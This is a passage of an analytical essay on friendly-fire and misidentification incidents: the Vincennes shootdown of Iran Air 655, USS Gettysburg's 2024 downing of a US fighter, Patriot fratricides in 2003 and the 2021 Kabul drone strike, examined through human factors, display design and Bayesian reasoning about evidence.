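At about 09:50 the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, 1100, that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his query at Flight 655 while it was over Bandar Abbas, and the equipment did not shift its aim as the plane flew on, so for almost 90 seconds he was still querying the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the U.S. Department of Defense investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

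The main Aegis computer, which matches each reply to a radar track, never held a Mode II code for the airliner. Another operator queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only Mode III. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so this did not rule out a military aircraft, but the Mode II reply, the only evidence that pointed specifically to an F-14, had not recurred. The crew kept the F-14 label. One officer jumped up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor also checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, attributes this partly to the darkness, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

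### A climbing aircraft reported as diving

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude near launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Nearly straight, 3 to 4 miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway | Veering off into an attack position |

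Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before he turned the firing key, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. The coordinator had been using every gap on the ship's internal voice circuit to keep the officers' attention on the aircraft, and towards the end he was shouting.

The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on as fact without checking the console in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. This differs from algorithm aversion, because he never weighed the computer's figure and rejected it. The large screens Rogers was watching showed an aircraft's position and heading but could not show its altitude.

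Three other crew members supported the coordinator. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that all of them had reached the conclusion independently. If they had simply heard it on the voice circuit, their agreement added almost nothing to the first report.

### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the recordings. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment". The Mode II report had convinced the coordinator that an F-14 was attacking, and he unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Stress and fixation on the task made this easier.

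Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, suggest that confirmation bias may have been at work. If so, this was an extreme case, because the coordinator had an unambiguous number on his screen. People usually show confirmation bias when the evidence is ambiguous, as when Johnson and colleagues' volunteers were slower to see that a man was harmless after a false warning.

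The evidence for the diagnosis is circumstantial. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty accepted that there could be a simpler cause. The coordinator may have misread range as altitude on his display, or he may have called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes. Some memories probably formed after the shot. One controller recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

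Cox blames a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474 and then switched to 4131, the number USS Sides was using. The computer system reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, when Rogers asked about 4474, he was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the aircraft described was the American jet.

The U.S. Department of Defense investigators ruled out a track mix-up, but they had only looked for two aircraft sharing the number 4131. That check would miss a question about the airliner that used its old number, 4474, which by then belonged to another aircraft. Their timeline shows an operator on the Vincennes selecting track 4474 for five seconds at 09:52, when that other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the crew's figure of 445 for the airliner. A mix-up would explain the wrong speed fairly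 well, but not why the coordinator kept reporting a descent as the airliner came closer.

### Unanswered warnings

Fogarty's timeline contains nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. The Navy had briefed ships entering the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The airliner's pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, was probably not listening to the international frequency either, because he was climbing and had to talk to two air traffic control centres.

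Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have realised they were meant for him. Most were addressed to an unknown aircraft or an Iranian fighter, identified by its course, speed and altitude. Only one, sent by USS Sides about 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that Rezaian could not have thought it was meant for someone else.

Captain Rogers counted the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostility. But silence is evidence of an attack only if an attacker is more likely than an airliner to stay silent, and neither was expected to answer on the military frequency.

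Pointing a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft would have been a better test. Military aircraft could detect the radar, and Iranian ones usually turned for home when they did. An airliner had no equipment to detect it and would fly on. Rogers ordered this when the aircraft was 20 miles away. One operator pressed the request button more than 20 times, but the inexperienced officer who had to authorise it did not complete the sequence before Rogers turned the firing key.

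### The assessment aboard USS Sides

USS Sides was about 18 miles away and received much the same data through a link between the ships' computers. Its captain, David Carlson, described his reasoning in an article by David Evans that the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1993. Carlson had heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and did not dispute it, but he judged that it was no threat because it was climbing and slow, it gave off no radar signals, and he knew of no F-14 that had ever attacked a ship. It also did not react when Sides pointed a missile-guidance radar at it. Carlson's account contradicts Cox, who writes that Carlson identified the aircraft as an airliner.

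Some of Carlson's sailors identified the aircraft as civilian from its code and thought it was carrying Muslim pilgrims. Two of them reportedly told the officer in charge of the ship's tactical picture, who did not recall being told. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after the missiles had hit.

Carlson was astonished when he heard Rogers announce that he would fire, but he did not object. He supposed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something that he did not. He later accepted part of the blame because he had not pressed Rogers to look again.

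Carlson had an easier task because his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Still, his judgement shows that the data available in those minutes were good enough to support holding fire.

### The official verdict

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew told him and how little time he had. He found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly close to a battle. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

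Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably was not decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 report, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that he had to assume was hostile, and would have had to treat it the same way.

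Crowe's argument excuses the errors by treating the evidence as almost irrelevant to the decision to fire. It implies a threshold for firing so low that the ship could shoot down an airliner that left a shared airport, flew towards it and did not answer, even if every operator made no mistakes. If Fogarty was right that accurate data might have stopped the launch, the threshold was higher and the false reports may have led to 290 deaths.

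Crist had ordered an administrative censure of one officer. The Secretary of Defense followed Crowe's recommendation and directed Crist to withdraw it, according to a second release of the U.S. Department of Defense report. Nobody else was disciplined, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

### The half-hour before

In the U.S. Naval Institute article, Evans mainly complains that senior officers focused on the last five minutes and ignored the earlier decisions that had made those minutes so busy. Rogers had taken the ship north at top speed for half an hour. He said he wanted to bring his helicopter back under the ship's protection, but the helicopter could travel three times as fast as the ship. Its pilot had also gone closer to the gunboats than his orders allowed.

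At 09:39 Rogers asked for permission to fire on the boats, which he described as closing on his ships. He received it at 09:41. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats turned towards the Vincennes at 09:42. Evans reports that the cruiser had crossed into Iranian waters by then. Cox adds that the squadron commander had countermanded a move towards the strait earlier that morning.

Rogers denied looking for trouble. Fogarty accepted that the boats had fired on the helicopter and then shown hostile intent towards the ships. Sailors on both ships reported small-arms fire.

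If the critics are right, much of the pressure came from a battle that Rogers could have avoided. Farther south, his crew would probably have watched Flight 655 from a greater distance and without a battle under way. This is a strong objection to where the ship was and what its captain was focused on, but it explains less about the misidentification. The aircraft stayed labelled an F-14 for about four minutes even though an officer questioned it, and a glance at a console would have corrected the altitude error, so extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check.

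### Displays for deciding under stress

Fogarty recommended adding an altitude option to the large screens, making the IFF query follow a selected aircraft, and including mock airliners in missile exercises. Crist set out to correct the instruction to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

The Stark and Vincennes incidents also prompted the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Changing the threshold for firing would have made one ship's error less likely only by making the other's more likely, so the researchers looked for training and displays that would help crews tell attackers from harmless aircraft.

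*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports an analysis of how the command teams of Aegis cruisers made decisions in 14 real incidents. Officers reached about 87% of 103 judgements about what was going on by matching features of the situation to past experience, and the other 13% by building a story that made sense of the facts. When they chose what to do, they compared several options only 5% of the time.

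Six pairs of experienced officers then worked through four 25-minute scenarios in a simulated combat information centre with standard displays. They made an average of 14 serious errors and took only half the actions their rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to defend the ship against an aircraft that was close enough to attack. Officers lost track of which contacts they had warned and how each had responded. There were only two cases in which they fired on an aircraft without first taking the required steps.

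With standard equipment, an officer could notice a descent only by remembering a contact's earlier altitude and comparing it with the current one. The TADMUS prototype plotted altitude, speed, course and range over time, so an officer could see a climb or a dive at a glance. Another panel listed the evidence for and against an assessment, along with the assumptions needed to reconcile them. On the Vincennes, a correct entry for "F-14 attacking" would have listed the aircraft's course and its failure to answer radio warnings as evidence for the assessment, and its steady climb and lack of radar signals as evidence against it.

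Morrison, Kelly, Moore and Hutchins (1996) tested the prototype with eight expert teams. With the new display, the teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. This is good evidence that the display reduced misses. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because a team that takes more defensive actions may be better at recognising threats or just readier to act. The problem persisted after the programme ended. In 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on American aircraft.

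### When to trust an expert's first impression

The display's designers drew on the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experienced people decide in emergencies. In Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, an expert recognizes a situation as a familiar type. That recognition suggests plausible goals, cues to watch, what to expect next and a response that has worked before. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the response, and changes or drops it if it seems likely to fail.

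The case for relying on this method is partly practical. Listing every option, weighting its merits and adding up the scores takes longer than an emergency allows, and an expert's memory holds many past cases that such a calculation would leave out. Klein found that experienced people make as many as 90% of their decisions without considering alternatives, but this doesn't show how often those decisions are right.

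Recognition can explain the decisions on both ships. When an aircraft left Bandar Abbas during a naval battle, the situation resembled the events of 18 April, and Rogers's crew responded to that resemblance. Carlson compared the aircraft's behaviour with what he expected of an attacking F-14 and found that it did not match. The aircraft's unexpected climb should have made the Vincennes' officers reconsider too, but they heard false reports of the dive they expected.

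Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of intuition, joined Klein to work out when such judgements can be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is right.

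The air picture over the Gulf only partly met the first condition. According to Hutchins and colleagues, about a dozen variables bear on whether an aircraft is a threat, and two or three are rarely enough to decide. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful cues for establishing that an aircraft had no hostile intent. An aircraft below 10,000 feet is more worrying and one above 20,000 feet usually is not, but Flight 655 spent its last two minutes between those altitudes. An enemy can also imitate a harmless flight, and Navy orders warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment.

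The crew did not meet the second condition. They had never been in combat. In an exercise on the way to the Gulf, they had distinguished attacking aircraft from other traffic, but mainly by using Mode IV, a coded IFF signal that identifies friendly military aircraft but cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy.

Patrols gave American crews little chance to learn to tell threatening aircraft from harmless ones. More than 1,000 airline flights a week crossed the Gulf, yet of the 150 challenges that American ships issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. A crew could easily conclude from this that an aircraft suspicious enough to challenge was almost certainly military. When a challenged aircraft turned away, nobody found out whether its pilot had meant to attack.

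Rogers told the investigators that he had the highest confidence in his air defence adviser, who had served on the ship for five years. In that time, the adviser had had little practice at telling an airliner running behind schedule from a fighter.

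## USS Gettysburg's attack on US aircraft, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet moments after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second missile narrowly missed another Super Hornet. The Gettysburg's officers thought they were shooting at cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Like the Vincennes, the ship carried a version of the Aegis combat system.

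The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on the Truman's deployment.

### From the strike to the shots

On the evening of 21 December, the Truman launched its first strike on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected. An American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air.

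The times below come from the newspaper Air Force Times and are in Zulu (Greenwich) time, which is three hours behind Yemen. They put the shots at about 2:25 a.m. local time, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts the first one shortly before 2 a.m.

| Zulu time | Events |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The Truman's aircraft take off for the strike |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
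| Later that evening | Commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships; aircraft begin returning to the carrier |
| 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires at the first Super Hornet; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires at the second Super Hornet |
| Just before 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

Several things went wrong as the jets came back, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The watch in the Gettysburg's combat information centre was changing over. The crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage so the ship's helicopter could land. The ship's IFF equipment malfunctioned, as did the radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft that might have filled the gap.

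The crew restored the cruiser's radar coverage only shortly before the ship fired. The two jets then appeared as unknown contacts, and people aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. That belief ruled out the most likely innocent explanation for anything flying towards the carrier, which was that a friendly aircraft was returning to land.

Station HYPO's unofficial account, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, adds that before the helicopter operation began, at least one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from an aircraft the ship later fired on. If so, the cruiser's crew had correctly identified the aircraft as friendly but lost that identification within minutes. This detail needs better support than that one source.

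### Two cockpits and a silent command

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its pilot saw the missile leave the Gettysburg and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards the jet, and the pilot and the weapon systems officer ejected.

The second crew, who had taken fuel from that jet shortly before, saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, put a hand on the ejection handle and told the other officer to "give it one more second". They saw the missile's motor burn out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. According to Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy’s investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign*, the ship stopped this missile, but the crew said it flew past and hit the sea.

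Investigators concluded that the first crew were right to eject and that the second crew would have been justified in ejecting too. The second crew's delay worked because they were still getting useful information, but it could easily have killed them.

The strike group's staff saw the first sign of trouble at 23:25, when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain neither cancelled an engagement nor ordered anyone to hold fire. TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the Gettysburg gave the aircrews conflicting information.

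Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. He would have had about a minute at most. A cease-fire order can work that quickly only if people have rehearsed it and anyone who sees a friendly aircraft under fire can give it. The Gettysburg's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

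### When silence looks like evidence

A working IFF system would have identified the Super Hornets, but the Gettysburg's had been failing intermittently for weeks. Several operators told investigators that it displayed old replies, failed to show coded military ones, or did not match replies to the tracks that ships share. The people on watch that night did not know it was down, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

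Their ignorance mattered because a missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment often fails to display replies from friendly aircraft. Suppose an officer estimates a 30% chance that an incoming contact is a missile before checking IFF. A missile never replies. The table shows how far a missing reply should raise that estimate, depending on how often the equipment displays a friendly aircraft's reply.

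| Friendly replies displayed | How much likelier silence is from a missile than from a friendly jet | Chance of a missile after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 times | 96% |
| 50% | 2 times | 46% |
| None | No likelier | 30% |

These figures are invented, but trusting a failed IFF system generally makes an officer too confident that a contact is a missile. In this example, the officer is 96% sure when the evidence supports only 30%. Checking the display again does not help, because it will still be blank.

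Link 16 could cause the same error. Aircraft use it to report their identity and position, but the Gettysburg had trouble with that function and repeatedly lost the whole network. An officer who believed both systems were working would have counted two missing signals as two separate reasons to suspect a missile. According to Air Force Times, the investigators described the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly.

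Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but the published accounts don't describe a computer identifying the jets as missiles. The equipment left the contacts unidentified, and the crew concluded that they were missiles. On the cruiser Vincennes, by contrast, the equipment received a real military identification reply, which an operator attributed to the wrong aircraft.

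An alert that IFF had failed would have helped the crew more than an extra minute to wait for a reply. They would also have been helped more by a rule that a missing reply counts as a sign of hostility only if the same equipment has recently identified a known friendly aircraft.

### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg had an important part in the strike group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. It had been apart from the carrier for nearly 60% of their time at sea on the deployment, and had rejoined the carrier's operations in the Red Sea only three days earlier.

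Before the deployment, the Navy had also cut joint training at sea from the planned ten days to two because it had too few refuelling ships on the US East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that the crews worked through a list of tasks and never had the chance to find out what did not work and try another way.

The Gettysburg then missed the planning for the strike on 21 December. The carrier's air wing gave an air defence briefing without full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and the briefing did not reach every unit involved. Members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the strike would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

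The plan changed during the night when the Houthis attacked early and commanders sent more of the strike jets to intercept drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, later said that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Aircraft would now be returning from a mission that the original plan had not described, and the cruiser's watch team had not understood even that plan.

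Each of these decisions took away something that Hodges could have used at 23:25. With a reliable return plan, an unidentified aircraft flying towards the carrier would have looked like a late arrival. After more time together, his crew might have known whom to call on the Truman, and the staff there might have known how quickly to interrupt. With an accurate report on the IFF, he would have known to give little weight to the lack of a response. Without these, he had to rely heavily on a contact's approach towards the carrier, which could have been either an attack or a jet returning.

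None of those earlier decisions required anyone to choose between lives in seconds. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. He thought a better assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were told. The Navy could have trained the group for longer, kept the ships together or delayed the strike until the cruiser's crew understood the plan. Each of these would have tied up ships, taken time or meant missing opportunities, and the Gettysburg had other work to do while it was away.

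### Neither reasonable nor prudent

The investigators found that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented the shot. Task & Purpose and Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* both quote that wording. TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which is probably a mistake.

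There is a serious case for Hodges. He had reason to expect cruise missiles, because the Houthis had fired some that night, and a missile that got through could have killed many people. If a missile would kill 38 people, about as many as died aboard USS Stark, and a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a jet, a captain who counts every life equally should fire on anything with more than a 5% chance of being a missile.

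But this calculation holds only if he could not check first. The investigators wrote that watch teams across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". If the carrier's staff could have told him in a few seconds which jets were still in the air, asking was worth a small risk. The second shot is even harder to justify, because by then someone had said on the radio that the ship was shooting at its own side, although it's unclear how many people on the Gettysburg heard this.

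The investigators described the captain as "constrained by a series of previous actions/decisions (both in and beyond his control)". They said he had a poor grasp of what was happening and his team could not help him regain a clear understanding. They still held him responsible, because he could have found out about the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared crew and done something about both.

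They also judged him against all the information available to him. This is a stricter test than the Vincennes inquiry applied when it excused that ship's captain largely because of what his crew had told him. The stricter test gives captains a reason to find out before a fight which of their systems are unreliable, but it can be unfair if the missing fact was on a screen that nobody had shown the captain. Relieving the captain also deals with only part of the problem, since the next one would inherit the same data link and schedule.

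The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. A senior official said that all the operators involved had faced "accountability actions", and that these could range from requalifying for a watch position to proceedings under military law. The Navy refused to publish the details. The investigators said that accounts of the incident had appeared on social media because some of the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be preventing a repeat.

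### Repairs and retraining

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up firmly enough to stop a superior's mistake. The summary does not mention the faulty IFF or Link 16, though officials discussed both with reporters.

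One official said that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy and its contractors had worked to correct it. More than 30 Navy surface ships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region, so other crews may have made decisions with similar gaps in their information. Between the incident and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis.

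The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of commands. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to put the lessons of such accidents into future training.

Better IFF should help a crew tell friendly aircraft from missiles, but forceful backup, in which sailors speak up to stop a mistake, is harder to teach. A junior sailor who wrongly shouts "friendly" may let a missile through, while one who stays silent usually has an excuse. Exercises would have to include friendly aircraft that look hostile and missiles that look friendly, and give credit for handling both. The Navy was also short of people to train, with 18,000 positions at sea unfilled when it released the report.

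### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot is an American ground-based system that can track aircraft and missiles, classify them and fire interceptors. Its computer had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) diving towards the battery.

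The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's IFF, got no reply and fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

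On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile.

A Patriot crew had little reason to question the computer's classification when they had no independent way to test it. In the Tornado case, the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm that classification. The Gettysburg's crew made the same kind of mistake with a contact that was merely unidentified, so a rule requiring operators to challenge the computer's classification would have helped more in Kuwait than in the Red Sea.

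### Losses in the war with Iran

Friendly fire happened again on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected and survived. In a preliminary account, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. The account did not explain how the Kuwaitis had misidentified three friendly aircraft.

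The cause of a more recent loss is still uncertain. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected off Oman, and a US drone boat took part in the rescue. The next day, Iran's military command said a second American F-16 had shot the jet down (Africanews, *U.S. F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The command cited its own air defence data, but Iran has an obvious interest in blaming the Americans.

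American accounts of the F-16's loss conflict. World Israel News' *‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the United States was investigating friendly fire among other explanations. It also cites an earlier Washington Post report in which an official said the Pentagon was treating the loss as a likely Iranian missile strike.

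IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) reports that Iranian officials asked one another in intercepted messages who had hit the jet, and that US intelligence had detected no flashes on the ground. Both details count somewhat against an Iranian missile, but neither rules one out, and they fit mechanical failure and friendly fire equally well.

An unnamed US official told reporters that, regardless of what brought down the F-16, near-misses from friendly fire were common in the strait. American aircraft protect merchant ships there by flying close to incoming drones and missiles, which the official said makes it "hard to tell what's what".

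## The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children, aged 2 to 16 according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war. Ahmadi was a 43-year-old engineer who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The officers behind the strike thought he was about to attack the city's airport, where US forces were finishing their evacuation of Afghanistan.

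Analysts watched one man in Kabul on live video for eight hours, and they became more confident in their mistaken judgement of him as the day went on. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had only minutes to identify a contact on a screen.

### A bombing and sixty warnings

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing that in the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of it conflicted. The intelligence repeatedly referred to a white Corolla and also included a report of a motorcycle. Analysts believed that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound, and as many as six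 Reaper drones watched it on the morning of the strike.

The danger was real. ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport the next day, some of them from near that compound. Given the warnings, it was reasonable to believe that an attack was likely, but much less likely that any given white Corolla belonged to the attackers, because Corollas are common.

The strike cell, the team that tracked and struck the car, worked from Qatar. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that Major General Chris Donahue, who was in Kabul, authorised the attack.

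### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Most of the observations below come from McKenzie's timeline. The Dallas Express, relying on New York Times reporting, gives innocent explanations for the bag, the passengers and the containers. Azmat Khan, a Times reporter who studied the drone footage, said in NPR's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022): "He is doing his job."

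| Local time | Observation | Analysts' reading | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | The Corolla stops at the suspected compound, and its occupants collect a bag | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop |
| 09:05 to 16:39 | Men get in and out at several places | Members of the cell | He was giving colleagues lifts |
| 09:35 to 11:22 | The men visit another compound and unload bags and jugs | A delivery of supplies for an attack | It was the aid group's office |
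| 12:11 to 13:27 | The car stops at an office building | Part of an erratic route, like those ISIS-K used to avoid cameras | He was running errands |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men carefully load heavy containers into the boot | Explosives | The containers held water |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard, the gate shuts and a man approaches | A staging post and an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home |

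Coincidences seemed to support some of the analysts' interpretations. The bomber on 26 August had used a computer bag, so analysts noticed when a similar bag changed hands. At about the time the men were unloading jugs, US forces learned that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. Later an analyst spotted a motorcycle near the car.

The first stop mattered most because it was the reason for following the car. McKenzie maintained that the compound was definitely linked to ISIS-K. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who later reviewed the strike, was less sure. He told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the failure was in connecting it to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Said still thought it reasonable to treat the Corolla as a vehicle of interest. That justified watching the car,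 but firing on it required much stronger evidence.

McKenzie told reporters that the strike was "not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he said his forces had acted under "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are partly true. His forces had watched the car for eight hours, a long time, but not long enough to learn what its driver did on an ordinary day. Time reports that American forces typically watch a target for days before such a strike. Airwars (2023), whose researchers track civilian deaths in air strikes, notes that loading water was part of Ahmadi's usual working day. A second day of surveillance might have shown the suspected bomb-maker making the same rounds.

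### Five signs with one cause

When asked how the team had reached its decision, McKenzie described the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence, the car's position and its nearness to the airport. Ambiguous signs do add up, but together they can be much weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose that after the first stop an analyst puts the chance that the car belongs to a bomber at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. During the day the analyst sees five signs: a bag changes hands, passengers come and go, the car makes many stops, the route winds, and men load heavy containers. Each sign would appear with 80% of bombers and 40% of innocent drivers. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each one:

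new odds = old odds × P(sign | bomber) / P(sign | innocent driver)

Each sign alone therefore doubles the odds. An analyst who treats the five signs as independent doubles the odds five times, gets 32 to 19, and concludes that the car is 63% likely to belong to a bomber.

But a man running errands for his employer will carry bags, give lifts, make stops and load the car in a single day. Suppose the 40% of innocent drivers who show any given sign are those out working, and they show all five, while the rest show none. Suppose too that 80% of bombers show all five and the rest show none. Any driver who shows one sign will then show the other four, whether or not he is a bomber, so those four add no evidence. The odds that he is a bomber double only once, to 2 to 19, which is a probability of about 10%.

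| Belief before the five signs | Belief if the signs are independent | Belief if they share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 2% |
| 5% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | 89% | 33% |

Real signs are rarely linked this tightly, so the correct belief would usually lie between the last two columns. A recent bombing raises an analyst's starting belief, which moves them down the table. Confirmation bias adds to the error by making each sign seem stronger evidence than it is. If the analyst who started at 5% expects a bomber, and so judges each sign to be three times as likely from a bomber instead of twice, treating the signs as independent raises their belief to 93%.

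More hours of the same video would not fix this, because an analyst who has mistaken a water jug for a bomb at two o'clock will probably mistake the next jug too. A different kind of evidence would help more. Suppose a check on the driver's identity would clear 90% of innocent drivers and wrongly clear 10% of bombers. An all-clear would divide the odds that the driver was a bomber by nine, lowering even the overconfident analyst's estimate from 63% to 16%. The investigation pages that Central Command later released record no attempt to check the Corolla's licence plate or identify its driver. Either would have been hard with no American forces outside the airport.

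An analyst who had correctly calculated a 10% chance that the target was a bomber could still have recommended the strike. If a missed bomber would kill 183 people, as the attack on 26 August did, and a mistaken strike would kill ten, the decision rule favours firing when the probability of a bomber is above 5%. The strike cell thought only two men were in the courtyard, which lowers that threshold to about 1%.

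That conclusion assumes that a second bomb would be as deadly as the first and that nobody could wait. McKenzie said that commanders had closed the airport gates for a time in response to the threats, so far fewer people might have been within reach of a car bomb. If the bomb would have killed 20 people, the threshold rises to 33%.

### The last two minutes

The Corolla entered the courtyard at 16:51, and the missile hit it at 16:53. McKenzie explained that the car was then about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had been all day, and could reach the boundary quickly. It was also stationary, which the team thought would reduce the danger to civilians. This is a fair argument if the car held a bomb, since a missile fired later, in traffic, could have killed more people.

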